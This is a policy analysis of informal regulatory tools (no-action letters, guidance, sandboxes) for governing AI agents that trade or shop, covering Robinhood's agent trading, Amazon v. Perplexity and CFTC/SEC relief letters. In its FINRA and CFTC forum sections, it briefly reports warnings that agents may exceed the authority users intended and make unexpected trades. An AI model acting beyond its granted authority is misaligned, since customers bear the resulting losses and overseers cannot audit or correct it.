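# No-action letters, guidance and sandboxes as ways to govern AI agents

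## What informal regulatory instruments are and why their speed matters

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as placing orders or making payments, without approval of each step. This permission to act distinguishes it from a chatbot. A chatbot can list the week's groceries, but an agent with a card number, an £80 limit and a standing instruction to keep the kitchen stocked can buy them. If the agent orders forty litres of milk by mistake, the loss could fall on the customer, the shop, the card issuer or the company that runs the agent. A default is the arrangement that determines who bears the loss unless someone changes it. Companies are writing the first defaults for agents in their own contract terms, as happened when agents launched at the US broker Robinhood.

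A regulator that wants different defaults can write a binding rule, but in the United States this usually takes years. Informal instruments are faster. These are statements or arrangements that shape conduct without the full procedure for a binding rule, and the main ones are no-action letters, interpretive guidance and regulatory sandboxes. Their appeal is mostly speed, because a company can easily adopt new terms while its product is still changing, but may have to rebuild the product to adopt the same terms three years later.

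### How regulators make each instrument

A company that cannot tell whether a planned product would break a rule can set out the facts to the agency's staff and ask for a no-action letter. If the staff grant the request, they reply that they will not recommend enforcement so long as the company keeps to those facts and to any conditions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, explains in *No Action Letters* that its staff may later change their position and only sometimes let other firms with substantially similar facts rely on a letter.

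The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sets out its procedure for requesting no-action letters in a rule, eCFR's *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*. The request must concern a proposed activity; staff do not answer hypotheticals and, except in extraordinary circumstances, do not excuse past conduct. Someone who knows the facts must certify them, and the firm must cite any law unfavorable to its request and report any material change afterwards. A no-action letter binds only the division that issued it, so the commissioners can still bring a case.

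An exemptive letter goes through the same procedure but has far more legal force, because it lifts a specific provision for the recipient and binds the Commission as well as the staff. Staff may sign one only if the Commission has the power to exempt and has delegated that power to their division. Under the CFTC's rule, only the named beneficiary can rely on either kind of letter. Competitors can at least read the terms of relief requested since January 2020. According to the CFTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about Publication of No-Action, Exemptive, or Interpretative Relief Letters*, the agency publishes both the request and the reply for these letters once it grants relief.

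Interpretive guidance is a regulator's published view of what existing law requires. Agency staff draft it without anyone having to apply, and either they or the agency's leadership issue it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the US statute on agency procedure, exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy from public comment, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. The exemption makes guidance quick to issue but open to legal challenge, since courts have their own tests for whether guidance functions as a rule. At the CFTC, guidance to an individual recipient takes the form of an interpretative letter, which binds only the issuing division but which others may also rely on.

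A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited trial of a product, sometimes with rules waived or enforcement relaxed. A regulator or legislature sets it up, companies apply, and the regulator picks a group of participants, often four to twenty according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. The regulator and participants meet regularly during the trial, and at the end the regulator often writes a report, which it may or may not publish. The benefits to participants vary. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow their national authority's guidance in good faith escape administrative fines but stay liable for damage to third parties, as The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* points out. In the US, a waiver of one state's law gives no protection against another's.

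The formal alternative is notice-and-comment rulemaking. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Observations on the SEC's Rulemaking Process* (2025), the SEC chair's office sets the agenda, one of three divisions drafts the rule, and economists estimate its likely costs and benefits. The commissioners then vote to propose the rule. The agency publishes it for public comment, staff revise the draft, and the commissioners vote again. The final rule has the force of law for everyone within its scope, including firms that were unaware of the proposal.

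An enforcement case concerns conduct that has already happened. An SEC investigation begins with a formal order that lets staff subpoena witnesses and documents, according to *How Long Does an SEC Investigation Take?*. Staff who intend to bring charges usually send a Wells notice, which warns the target and gives it a chance to reply. The agency then goes to federal court or opens an administrative proceeding, unless the parties settle or the agency drops the matter. The outcome binds the parties, and everyone else has to infer from it how the agency interprets the law.

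### How long each one takes

Binding rules are slow to make. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, found that an economically significant rule took about two and a half years on average from its first appearance on an agency's agenda. The average exceeded four years when the agency issued an advance notice, which adds a round of consultation before the proposal. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), which reports these figures, cautions that the rules given this extra round may simply be the harder ones.

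Public comment takes up little of this time. The SEC's inspector general found comment periods of 30 to 92 days for rules proposed from 2018 to 2022, so even the longest would fill about a tenth of Public Citizen's average. The rest goes to drafting, economic analysis, internal review and reading comments. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* also lists limited resources and more pressing work as causes. Shortening the comment period therefore saves little time, and it can invite legal challenges. When the SEC allowed 31 days for comment on a rule about proxy voting advice, one federal appeals court remarked that the period "seems to have been designed to elicit as few comments as possible", though it struck down part of the rule on other grounds. A second appeals court found the 31 days sufficient.

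If agencies find good cause, they can bind people quickly by issuing a final rule first and taking comments afterwards. They seldom do this for large matters outside emergencies, and a new kind of shopping software would be hard to justify as one. GAO counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them as interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal, and 55 of those were responses to the COVID-19 pandemic.

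There is little evidence on how long no-action letters take. Under the CFTC's rule, applicants have 30 days to answer staff's questions or their request will likely be denied, but staff have no deadline, and their silence does not count as approval. In 2007, the SEC's corporation finance staff aimed to comment within 30 days on requests that did not concern shareholder proposals, and met that goal about half the time. Guidance has no statutory deadline either, and takes as long as officials need to agree on a text.

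Sandbox tests run from three months to two years in the Future of Privacy Forum's survey. These figures exclude the time a government needs to set up the sandbox, which can be considerable. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and gave member states until August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In May 2026, when one of the 27 member states had a sandbox in operation, EU legislators provisionally agreed to move the deadline to August 2027.

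Enforcement is slow. In fiscal 2018 the SEC took an average of 25 months from opening a matter to its first enforcement action, against a target of 20, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019). That average excludes the time after filing, so contested cases take much longer. The last steps before filing are faster. Targets now have four weeks to answer a Wells notice, up from two, according to CFO Brew's *SEC to extend probe response timeline* (2026). By statute, staff must normally file or decide against filing within 180 days of sending the notice, with exceptions for complex cases.

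British figures are worse. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, closed 101 investigations between November 2024 and July 2025, and the law firm Ashurst puts their average length at 62 months. The FCA was clearing old cases at the time, which raised the average. It has told Parliament of five recent investigations that reached a public outcome in under 16 months, but according to Mondaq's *FCA enforcement end of term report*, almost 60% of the FCA's open regulatory investigations had already lasted more than two years.

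These durations have different start and end points, so they can't be reliably ranked to the month. But a letter or guidance note can plausibly appear within months, while a significant rule or a first enforcement action takes around two years or more. By then, a software company may have replaced its product several times.

### The control dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the classic argument about timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

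Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the problems with leaded petrol or air pollution. By the time those problems were clear, decades later, change had become very hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, presents the argument as a choice between predicting problems early, which fails because the predictions are unreliable, and reacting to them later, which fails because the technology has become rigid.

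Collingridge did not believe that better forecasting would solve the problem. He agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that nobody can prove decisions about technology right beforehand, so he recommended decisions that people can easily correct. A mistake should be quick and inexpensive to discover, do little damage in the meantime, and take little time or money to fix. He tested the idea on large projects, including nuclear power stations, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He concluded that hard-to-correct technologies have long lead times, large units and high capital costs, and depend on specialised infrastructure.

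An AI agent has few of these signs of rigidity, though the data centres behind it may have more. Its maker can release a new version overnight. Rigidity is more likely to develop in the arrangements around the software.

### How defaults harden

Collingridge argues that technologies become entrenched as they grow to depend on each other, until changing one means changing many. Technical standards for agents could cause such entrenchment quickly. Suppose shops, card networks and agent makers settle on a message format for an agent's order that has no field for the spending limit the customer set. To add the field later, they would all have to change their systems together.

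Contract terms spread by imitation. If the first large provider makes customers bear the loss from a mistaken order, rivals can copy the clause, and a company that offers refunds then pays a cost its competitors avoid. Collingridge similarly saw competition as a cause of rigidity, because rivals end up improving the same design and stop looking at others.

Users' habits also make change harder, because people who have not checked a purchase in a year may mistake a new confirmation screen for a fault. Investors who paid for growth on the existing terms could lose money from any change, so they have a reason to fight it. Court precedent is probably the hardest layer to change. Once an appeals court has enforced a clause of this kind against a customer, lower courts follow the ruling, lawyers draft contracts to match, and reversing the rule may take legislation.

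These are all reasons to act early, but a regulator that does so commits itself when it knows least. Suppose staff grant a no-action letter on condition that a human approves every trade above $1,000. Other firms then design their agents around the same figure, hoping to get the same letter. If the figure is wrong, it becomes entrenched in the same ways as a company's bad clause, but with a regulator's backing. The company that asked for the letter also described the facts and probably suggested the conditions, which creates a risk of capture, where the industry steers regulation towards its own interests.

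Croy's criticism of Collingridge adds to the difficulty. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, for monitoring among other things, and early on nobody can measure that cost or say how much is worth spending. Trying to keep all options open doesn't solve the problem, since every decision closes some and opens others. Croy proposes only ensuring that some of the several paths under development are easy to correct.

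One argument for informal instruments is that officials can revise them more easily than formal rules. SEC staff reserve the right to change a position they took in an earlier no-action letter, and a sandbox ends on a set date. Amending a final rule generally requires a new proposal, a new round of comments and a new vote.

Staff can withdraw a letter in an afternoon, but that doesn't undo the software, contracts and habits that developed under it. Collingridge also wanted people to discover mistakes quickly, and a letter with no reporting requirement gives the regulator little information for doing so. Early informal terms therefore seem a reasonable bet mainly when they have an end date and require the company to report results. Even then, a new agency head can drop good terms as easily as bad ones.

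### Five questions for every case

Five questions let readers compare cases as different as a letter to a lender and a state's trial of automated prescriptions.

Any account of how fast a regulator issued an informal instrument needs a start date and an end date, because the measures of elapsed time above differ widely. It also needs to compare those dates with the product's launch date.

What did it require? Some instruments impose spending caps, human approval or reports. Others ask for nothing that the company was not already doing.

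A no-action letter may bind only one division of one agency, leaving courts, other regulators and injured customers free to act.

Judging a trial requires knowing what was measured. The number of firms admitted or the amount of money raised is weak evidence of whether customers lost out, and someone has to collect the figures on losses while the trial is still running.

An instrument is legally durable if it survives a court challenge, a change of leadership and claims by people it does not bind. An assessment of durability should also cover what companies do, because a design that a letter encouraged may remain the default after the letter lapses.

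## Robinhood and Amazon: companies set the first terms for AI agents

Between November 2025 and May 2026, two large companies tried to set the terms for AI agents without waiting for a regulator to write rules. Robinhood, which has 27.7 million customers, let outside agents trade on its platform under its own conditions. Amazon asked a court to keep another company's shopping agent out of its store.

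### How an outside agent trades at Robinhood

Robinhood launched Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026. Customers connect their own AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside apps and services. Robinhood runs a server with a fixed set of commands. One command simulates an order and returns any warnings, another places the order, and another cancels it, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. The agent chooses a command, and Robinhood's systems carry it out.

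To set this up, the customer pastes the server's address into the agent's settings, logs in to Robinhood and opens a separate account for the agent. The agent can trade only in that account, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the account numbers, balances, holdings and order history of every account the customer has at Robinhood. A customer who gives an agent $500 to trade with may therefore also be sharing details of much larger accounts with an AI company.

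Robinhood's launch announcement (2026) promised a notification of every trade, a live feed of the agent's activity and a button to disconnect it. The notifications and feed help customers notice a bad trade after it has happened. Agents would preview orders "when appropriate" before placing them, but customers could let them trade without asking for approval. Robinhood also launched a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit set by the customer and optional approval of each purchase.

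### Who bears the loss

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day. The agent relies on old prices and buys on ten days when the stock has not fallen. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the loss, because the company disclaims responsibility for losses from agents' decisions. It also says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. In its launch announcement, however, Robinhood offers help with disputes and says support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. Robinhood therefore expects to have evidence of an agent's mistake, but it does not promise to reimburse the customer.

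A contract between a broker and its customer can't settle what the broker owes under securities law. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* points to two existing rules. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires firms to supervise trading, and the SEC requires risk checks before an order reaches the market. It is unclear how either rule applies to an agent that a customer brings to the broker. FINRA already fined Robinhood $70 million for supervisory failures in 2021.

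Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, ask who the legal adviser would be if an agent's recommendations count as investment advice. It could be the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool. Market abuse law also depends on human intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it. If an agent places and withdraws orders by its own logic, it is hard to say whose intent counts. The lawyers think the SEC may answer such questions case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation.

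### Growth and changes since the launch

Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had opened one and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, though many are probably requests for data rather than trades. In late October, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that the accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's Chinese transcript of the call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

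Take-up roughly doubled in under three months, but the accounts hold little money so far. About one customer in 185 has an agent account. The average balance is around $1,700, or less if the number of accounts has kept growing since September. Together, the accounts hold about 0.06% of the assets on Robinhood's platform. A Robinhood vice president told The Information in July that customers were mostly experimenting, for instance by pitting agents against each other. None of these figures measures customers' gains or losses.

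Robinhood's agent product began with stocks only, and the company added options within weeks. Adding options could weaken the main safeguard, the separate account. A later product page, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. If agents can use those strategies, losses could exceed the deposit in that account.

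In September the company also announced Robinhood Agents, which customers build inside its app from a choice of AI models. Tenev told investors in October that agentic trading was working in the app. These agents need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Robinhood earns most of its revenue from customers' trading, so it had a commercial reason to leave approvals off, and it deserves credit for not doing so. The change also shows how easily a broker can alter a software setting four months after a launch.

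Robinhood's liability terms have not changed in the same way. On the page for the in-app product, the company still disclaims control and supervision of "third-party AI agents". That description is reasonable for software that the customer found elsewhere and connected, but it is harder to defend for an agent that Robinhood offers in its own app, running on a model from Robinhood's list.

### What House members asked, and what FINRA had said

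Seven House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on 23 June, 27 days after the launch. In their letter (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026), they asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July, but as members of the minority party they can't compel a reply.

The members asked whether the SEC had given any broker or AI developer "formal approval, no-action relief, exemptive relief, or interpretive guidance" for the launch. Robinhood's announcement mentions none, though this doesn't rule out private conversations with SEC staff. The members also asked about such conversations and whether the SEC had consulted the AI companies.

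The members also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended guardrails, including limits on funding and order size, trade approvals, transaction logs and restrictions on customer data. Robinhood had already chosen its own version of several of these, so the members were in effect asking whether anyone outside the company had checked its choices.

The members' most important question is whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties. These include supervision, record-keeping and Regulation Best Interest, the SEC rule that a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment. If the duties stay the same, Robinhood's disclaimers matter much less than they appear to. The members also asked when a developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether many agents with similar training could sell at once and deepen a market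 fall. They urged the SEC to revisit a rule it proposed in 2023 but never adopted, on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software.

Before the launch, FINRA executive Ruppert warned in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that their chains of reasoning can be hard to audit. FINRA also recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where humans need to oversee them, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

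This advice is sensible, but it was of limited use for judging Robinhood's product. Ruppert's article describes agents that brokers use in their own business, including ones that execute trades, not agents that customers bring. It also carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones, so it is not interpretive guidance. It doesn't address whether FINRA's supervision rule covers a customer's agent.

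### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity is an AI company whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity over the assistant on 4 November 2025, according to Law360. The outcome of the appeal depended on the assistant's design. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

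Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. The federal law lets a company sue anyone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorization, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

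Perplexity replied that its assistant does what a person does with a browser, and compared it to Safari filling in an address at checkout. The company also accused Amazon of using the case to stifle AI rivals. Amazon called the tool "a textbook violation" of both laws, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon an order barring Perplexity's agents from protected areas of its store while the case continued, as Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reported. By early April, the court had suspended that order after an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

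At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

On 4 August the judges ruled for Perplexity. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and they held that the assistant is neither because it is a tool. They found that the user was the one using it to enter Amazon's system, since Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win on the federal claim, and the California claim failed for the same reason.

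The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could expose shoppers to prosecution for using an agent, since the law carries criminal penalties (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on agents and the hacking law. The judges decided only what "access" means under these two laws, on the facts before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Rijo's article reads too much into the ruling when it introduces it as leaving retailers with agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

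Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then resumed in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how its own servers behave. The ruling depends on that behavior, so if evidence showed that the servers connect to Amazon directly, the judges' reasoning would no longer fit the facts.

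### What is fixed and what a regulator could still change

Users bear risk in both episodes. Robinhood's customers accept the losses from an agent's trades by contract. The Ninth Circuit now regards Comet's users as the ones who access Amazon. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could sue its own customers instead of Perplexity. Suing them would be unpopular, but Amazon could more easily close their accounts. The ruling does not settle who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing.

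Changing Robinhood's liability for agents' trades would probably cost less now than later. The SEC could state in guidance that a broker has the same duties whether a person or an agent places the order. Robinhood would then have to spend more on supervision, and perhaps on compensation, but the accounts affected hold only $250 million. The cost will rise as customers deposit more and as other brokers copy Robinhood's terms.

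Robinhood can also easily change what data agents can access, because every outside agent goes through the company's own server. It could limit agents to data from the separate account unless the customer chooses to share more, and AI developers wouldn't have to rebuild anything. A total ban on wider access would remove a useful feature, since some customers want an agent to analyse their whole portfolio. Robinhood could cap order sizes in the same way.

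Access to shops is harder for a regulator to influence. Lower courts in the nine states must follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of the hacking law, and agency guidance can't overrule it. The ruling also gives developers a reason to run agents through the user's computer instead of connecting their own servers to the shop's. That design follows from the wording of a 1986 law rather than a judgment about safety, so it may or may not be the safest. Shops' terms of service and the technical blocks some shops use can still be changed. Amazon has already blocked Muse, Meta's agent, from its store.

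Neither episode has produced a general rule on whether agents must identify themselves. Robinhood can tell an agent's orders from a customer's because the agent has its own connection and account. A shop can't be sure of telling them apart, because Comet behaves like an ordinary browser and the judges did not require it to identify itself. Payment companies are meanwhile building their own systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses digital tokens that let an agent pay within set limits, and Stripe and Google have launched rival systems. While the companies are still writing the formats, a regulator could ask them to make every agent's order show which agent placed it and how much the customer allowed it to spend.

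## No-action letters at the US derivatives regulator

Robinhood launched its agent product without terms from a regulator. Makers of software for trading futures and other derivatives have had such terms since 2002, when CFTC staff began explaining in letters when these companies must register as brokers. The staff loosened the terms twice in 2026, first for one company and then for passive software providers generally. The terms cover only software that leaves trading decisions to the user, so they exclude most AI agents, although the staff did not write them with agents in mind.

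### The original terms for software vendors

An introducing broker solicits or accepts customers' derivatives orders for pay, while another firm holds the customers' money. It must register with the CFTC, and so must the staff who deal with customers. Registration brings capital requirements, compliance duties and regular reporting, according to Karanja's *CFTC Clears Passive Crypto Trading Software From Broker Rule* (2026). Software that carries an order from a customer's screen to a broker comes close to "accepting" it, so vendors needed to know whether they had to register.

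The staff answered in a series of interpretative letters that began in 2002, according to the law firm Katten. Manatt's *The CFTC Just Drew a Line Between Wallets and Brokers* dates the framework to letters from 2006 to 2008. Both firms describe much the same test. A vendor could stay unregistered if its customers already had a broker and it did not recommend a particular one. Its software could not give express signals to buy or sell, and the vendor could not solicit or accept orders. Its fees could not be linked to what brokers charged for executing orders, and it could not take money from its customers' brokers.

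These terms suited a vendor that sold subscriptions to people who already traded. They also removed one reason for the vendor to encourage trading, since it could not earn more when its users traded more.

### What Phantom can do, and on what conditions

Phantom Technologies makes a crypto wallet, an app that stores the cryptographic keys to a user's assets. The wallet is self-custodial, so the user controls the assets and Phantom can't move them. Phantom wanted to let users trade derivatives through the app at exchanges and brokers registered with the CFTC. These included event contracts, which pay out if a specified event happens, and perpetual contracts, which track a price and have no expiry date.

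Phantom's plan broke several of the old terms. The company wanted to introduce users to particular brokers and exchanges, advertise particular contracts, charge a fee on each trade and take a share of its partners' revenue. On 17 March 2026, staff nonetheless agreed not to recommend enforcement if Phantom did all this without registering as an introducing broker. The relief, Letter 26-09, covers registration "solely in relation to these activities", according to the CFTC's announcement (2026).

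In exchange, Phantom has to stay passive. It can't hold or control users' assets, generate express buy or sell signals, or exercise discretion in routing or executing orders. Users' money stays with a registered broker or the exchange's clearing house (Valdez, Yatter and colleagues, 2026, *What the CFTC's New No-Action Relief Really Means for Self-Custody Crypto Wallets*).

The letter has ten conditions, several of which protect users directly. Phantom must tell users about its fees, conflicts of interest and the risks of trading, and they must acknowledge these disclosures. Users must also become direct customers of the broker or exchange, so they can still reach their positions if Phantom's app fails. Phantom's marketing must follow the rules for registered brokers. Phantom must also keep records, report any insolvency and consent to the CFTC's jurisdiction. That consent makes it harder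 for the company to argue later that the agency has no power over it.

The most commercially important condition is joint and several liability. Phantom and each partner must agree in writing that both are liable for Phantom's violations of derivatives law, so a claimant could recover the full amount from either one. This gives a registered exchange good reason to inspect Phantom's compliance before signing up. But because the condition concerns violations of the law, the letter doesn't settle who pays if the app sends an order twice by mistake.

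Manatt calls this "regulatory relief with real teeth", which is fair with regard to Phantom's conduct. The conditions do less to help the CFTC learn from the arrangement. Phantom must keep records, which CFTC staff could request, but none of the ten conditions requires it to report how many people trade through the app, how much they lose or how often they complain.

The letter also has no end date. It lasts until a CFTC rule or guidance on software providers takes effect, and staff can change or end it before then. One week before the letter, CFTC chairman Michael Selig had directed staff to prepare such guidance.

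### From one company to a whole class

For six months, only Phantom could rely on the letter. Even so, Manatt advised other wallet makers to consider modelling their compliance programmes on Phantom's conditions before the wider guidance arrived.

In July, Phantom and the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, petitioned the CFTC for broader protection. On 17 September, staff issued Staff Letter 26-25, which, according to Newsroom America, gives providers of passive software relief similar to Phantom's. Staff took at most eleven weeks, though they had worked out most of the terms in March.

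According to Karanja, the relief lets the software display market data and send users' orders, but only to firms and exchanges registered with the CFTC, and it ends if the provider adds custody, trading signals or discretion over trades. Two days earlier, the CLARITY Act, a bill on crypto regulation, had failed to advance in the Senate with 49 of the 60 votes it needed. The staff position therefore gave software companies some certainty while the bill was stalled.

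Crypto firms wanted the CFTC to keep their products out of the usual registration categories, while some traditional finance firms urged it to be careful, according to Law360's *Crypto Firms Urge CFTC To Tailor Rules, CME Urges Caution*. CME, the large futures exchange, may be right to urge caution, but it also has a commercial interest in slowing down new rivals.

### The SEC staff's parallel statement

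Between the two CFTC letters, SEC staff took a similar step for securities, publishing the *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026) on 13 April 2026. It covers apps and websites that help people use a self-custodial wallet to trade crypto assets that count as securities, such as tokenised shares. Any provider that meets its dozen conditions can rely on it without applying.

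The app turns the user's choices (what to buy, how much and at what price) into commands that a blockchain can read, and the user signs them. The provider can't recommend trades, hold users' money, or take or route orders. Law firm Fox Rothschild's *Crypto Trading App Statement Advances SEC's New Direction* describes a company that does any of these things as a broker.

The two agencies' staff differ most on payment. The CFTC staff let Phantom take a share of its partners' revenue, while the SEC staff allow only a fixed charge to the user that doesn't depend on the product or trading venue. The SEC's approach removes a reason to steer users towards whichever venue pays most, while the CFTC's leaves that reason in place and relies on disclosure. A wallet maker that wants to offer both derivatives and tokenised shares could therefore need two fee models, and Fenwick's *Wallet to Wall Street*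 advises such firms to check each agency's conditions separately.

The CFTC staff's relief covers only registered exchanges and brokers, while the SEC statement also covers decentralised venues, where software on a blockchain matches or prices the trades.

The statement lapses in April 2031, five years after publication, unless the SEC's commissioners act first. Hester Peirce, the commissioner who leads the SEC's work on crypto, would prefer something more permanent. The end date forces the agency to review the terms, but by 2031 many trading apps will have been built under them, and letting them lapse could disrupt far more businesses than it would today.

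The statement does not apply to ordinary shares, so it gives Robinhood no relief for agents that trade them. As a registered broker, Robinhood would not need this kind of relief.

### Testing three tools against the conditions

Suppose three apps connect to the same registered exchange, which offers a contract that pays $1 if the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates at its next meeting.

One app shows that the contract costs 42 cents and charts how the price has moved. This is well within the CFTC staff's terms, and since the app takes no orders, its maker may not need relief at all. Cooley's *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief to Self-Custodial Crypto-Wallet Application* (2026) notes that price comparisons alone do not amount to brokerage on the securities side either. The maker still has to be careful with wording, because a banner that reads "buy now" is an express signal, which the CFTC staff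 rule out. If the app compared venues for tokenised shares, labelling one of them "best price" would break the SEC staff's terms.

Another app passes on a user's order for 100 contracts at 42 cents or less on a named exchange. This also qualifies, provided the maker meets the other conditions. A standing order to buy if the price falls to 35 cents probably qualifies too, because it leaves the software no discretion. But if the app chose between two exchanges, or held the order back to wait for a better price, it would be exercising discretion.

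This case becomes more complicated if the order app uses a language model to turn plain-English requests into orders. The model has little to interpret in "Buy 100 at 42 cents", but it has to choose the size, price and timing when someone types "get me a decent position before the meeting". The SEC statement also requires an app to prepare trades using only software that runs on objective parameters that are disclosed in advance and that outsiders can verify. A maker could publish the price and quantity limits around a language model, but would struggle to show that the model itself meets that standard.

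With the last app, the user deposits $500 with the exchange and tells the app to profit from news about interest rates. The app reads the news and decides which contracts to buy, how many and when. It falls outside the CFTC staff's relief because it exercises discretion, and an equivalent app for tokenised shares would also fall outside the SEC statement.

Asking the user to approve each trade would not make the software passive under these terms. An app that proposes buying 100 contracts has given a buy signal, even if the user makes the final decision. Approval is still often a sensible safeguard against an agent's mistakes.

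The trade-picking app can still be legal without the relief, but its maker loses the staff's assurance and has to work out what the ordinary law requires. The maker may have to register as an introducing broker, and quite possibly as a commodity trading advisor, the category for those paid to advise others on derivatives trading. The Phantom letter gives no relief from the second requirement. An existing CFTC exemption covers some advisers who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor their advice to particular clients, but an agent that trades for its user directs that user's account.

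CFTC staff acted quickly on software that carries out trading decisions but have set no new terms for software that makes them. AI agents that make trading decisions are therefore in much the same legal position as before March 2026. No staff position offers an agent's developer relief in exchange for spending limits, trade logs or reports of losses.

The terms may also encourage companies to split the work, with one deciding on trades and another sending the orders. Suppose a user connects an outside AI agent to a passive wallet app. The agent decides what to buy, and the wallet sends the order as if the user had entered it. The wallet maker can say it exercised no discretion, and the AI developer can say it has no arrangement with any exchange. Robinhood's disclaimers for outside agents rest on a similar division. It is unclear whether the CFTC staff would regard an order from such an agent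 as the user's own. If they did, the relief would allow agents to trade through software that qualifies only because it is passive. The staff could close this gap by requiring wallet makers to identify orders that come from agents.

### The October forum on autonomous agents

The CFTC discussed some of these questions on 28 October 2026, at the first of a series of public forums run by its Innovation Task Force. The agency had set up the task force in March to work on AI, autonomous systems, crypto and prediction markets. One of the two sessions covered whether and how the CFTC's rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for someone. The agenda included no proposed rule or policy change, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

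In his speech, Selig described a refrigerator that earns rewards by staking Ether (locking up the cryptocurrency to help run its network) and spends them on groceries. He asked whether the developer of such software would have to register, who would be responsible for what it did, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. Current rules depend on regulators knowing who each market participant is and what role it plays, and both are harder to establish when an agent holds assets and trades for someone else.

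According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), Selig also said agents could benefit small traders and businesses by giving them risk-management tools like those large institutions use. But he warned that agents could make unexpected choices when markets shift, and that agents built on similar models might all trade the same way. In June, House members had raised with the SEC the same worry about correlated selling.

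Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. As of early December, the CFTC does not appear to have issued a rule, guidance or a no-action letter on autonomous agents since the forum.

A forum is a reasonable start, because the CFTC doesn't yet know much about how people use these agents. But a request for industry feedback mostly draws responses from companies that want permission. The agency could learn more from a small trial that required participants to report customers' losses and orders that users had not intended.

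### Whom a no-action letter binds

Letter 26-09 does not bind the CFTC's commissioners, but they rarely have reason to contradict their own staff, and Selig's CFTC has turned away from making policy through enforcement. A later chairman could take a different view. Phantom could also lose the protection if it materially changed its product, even if the CFTC never withdrew the letter.

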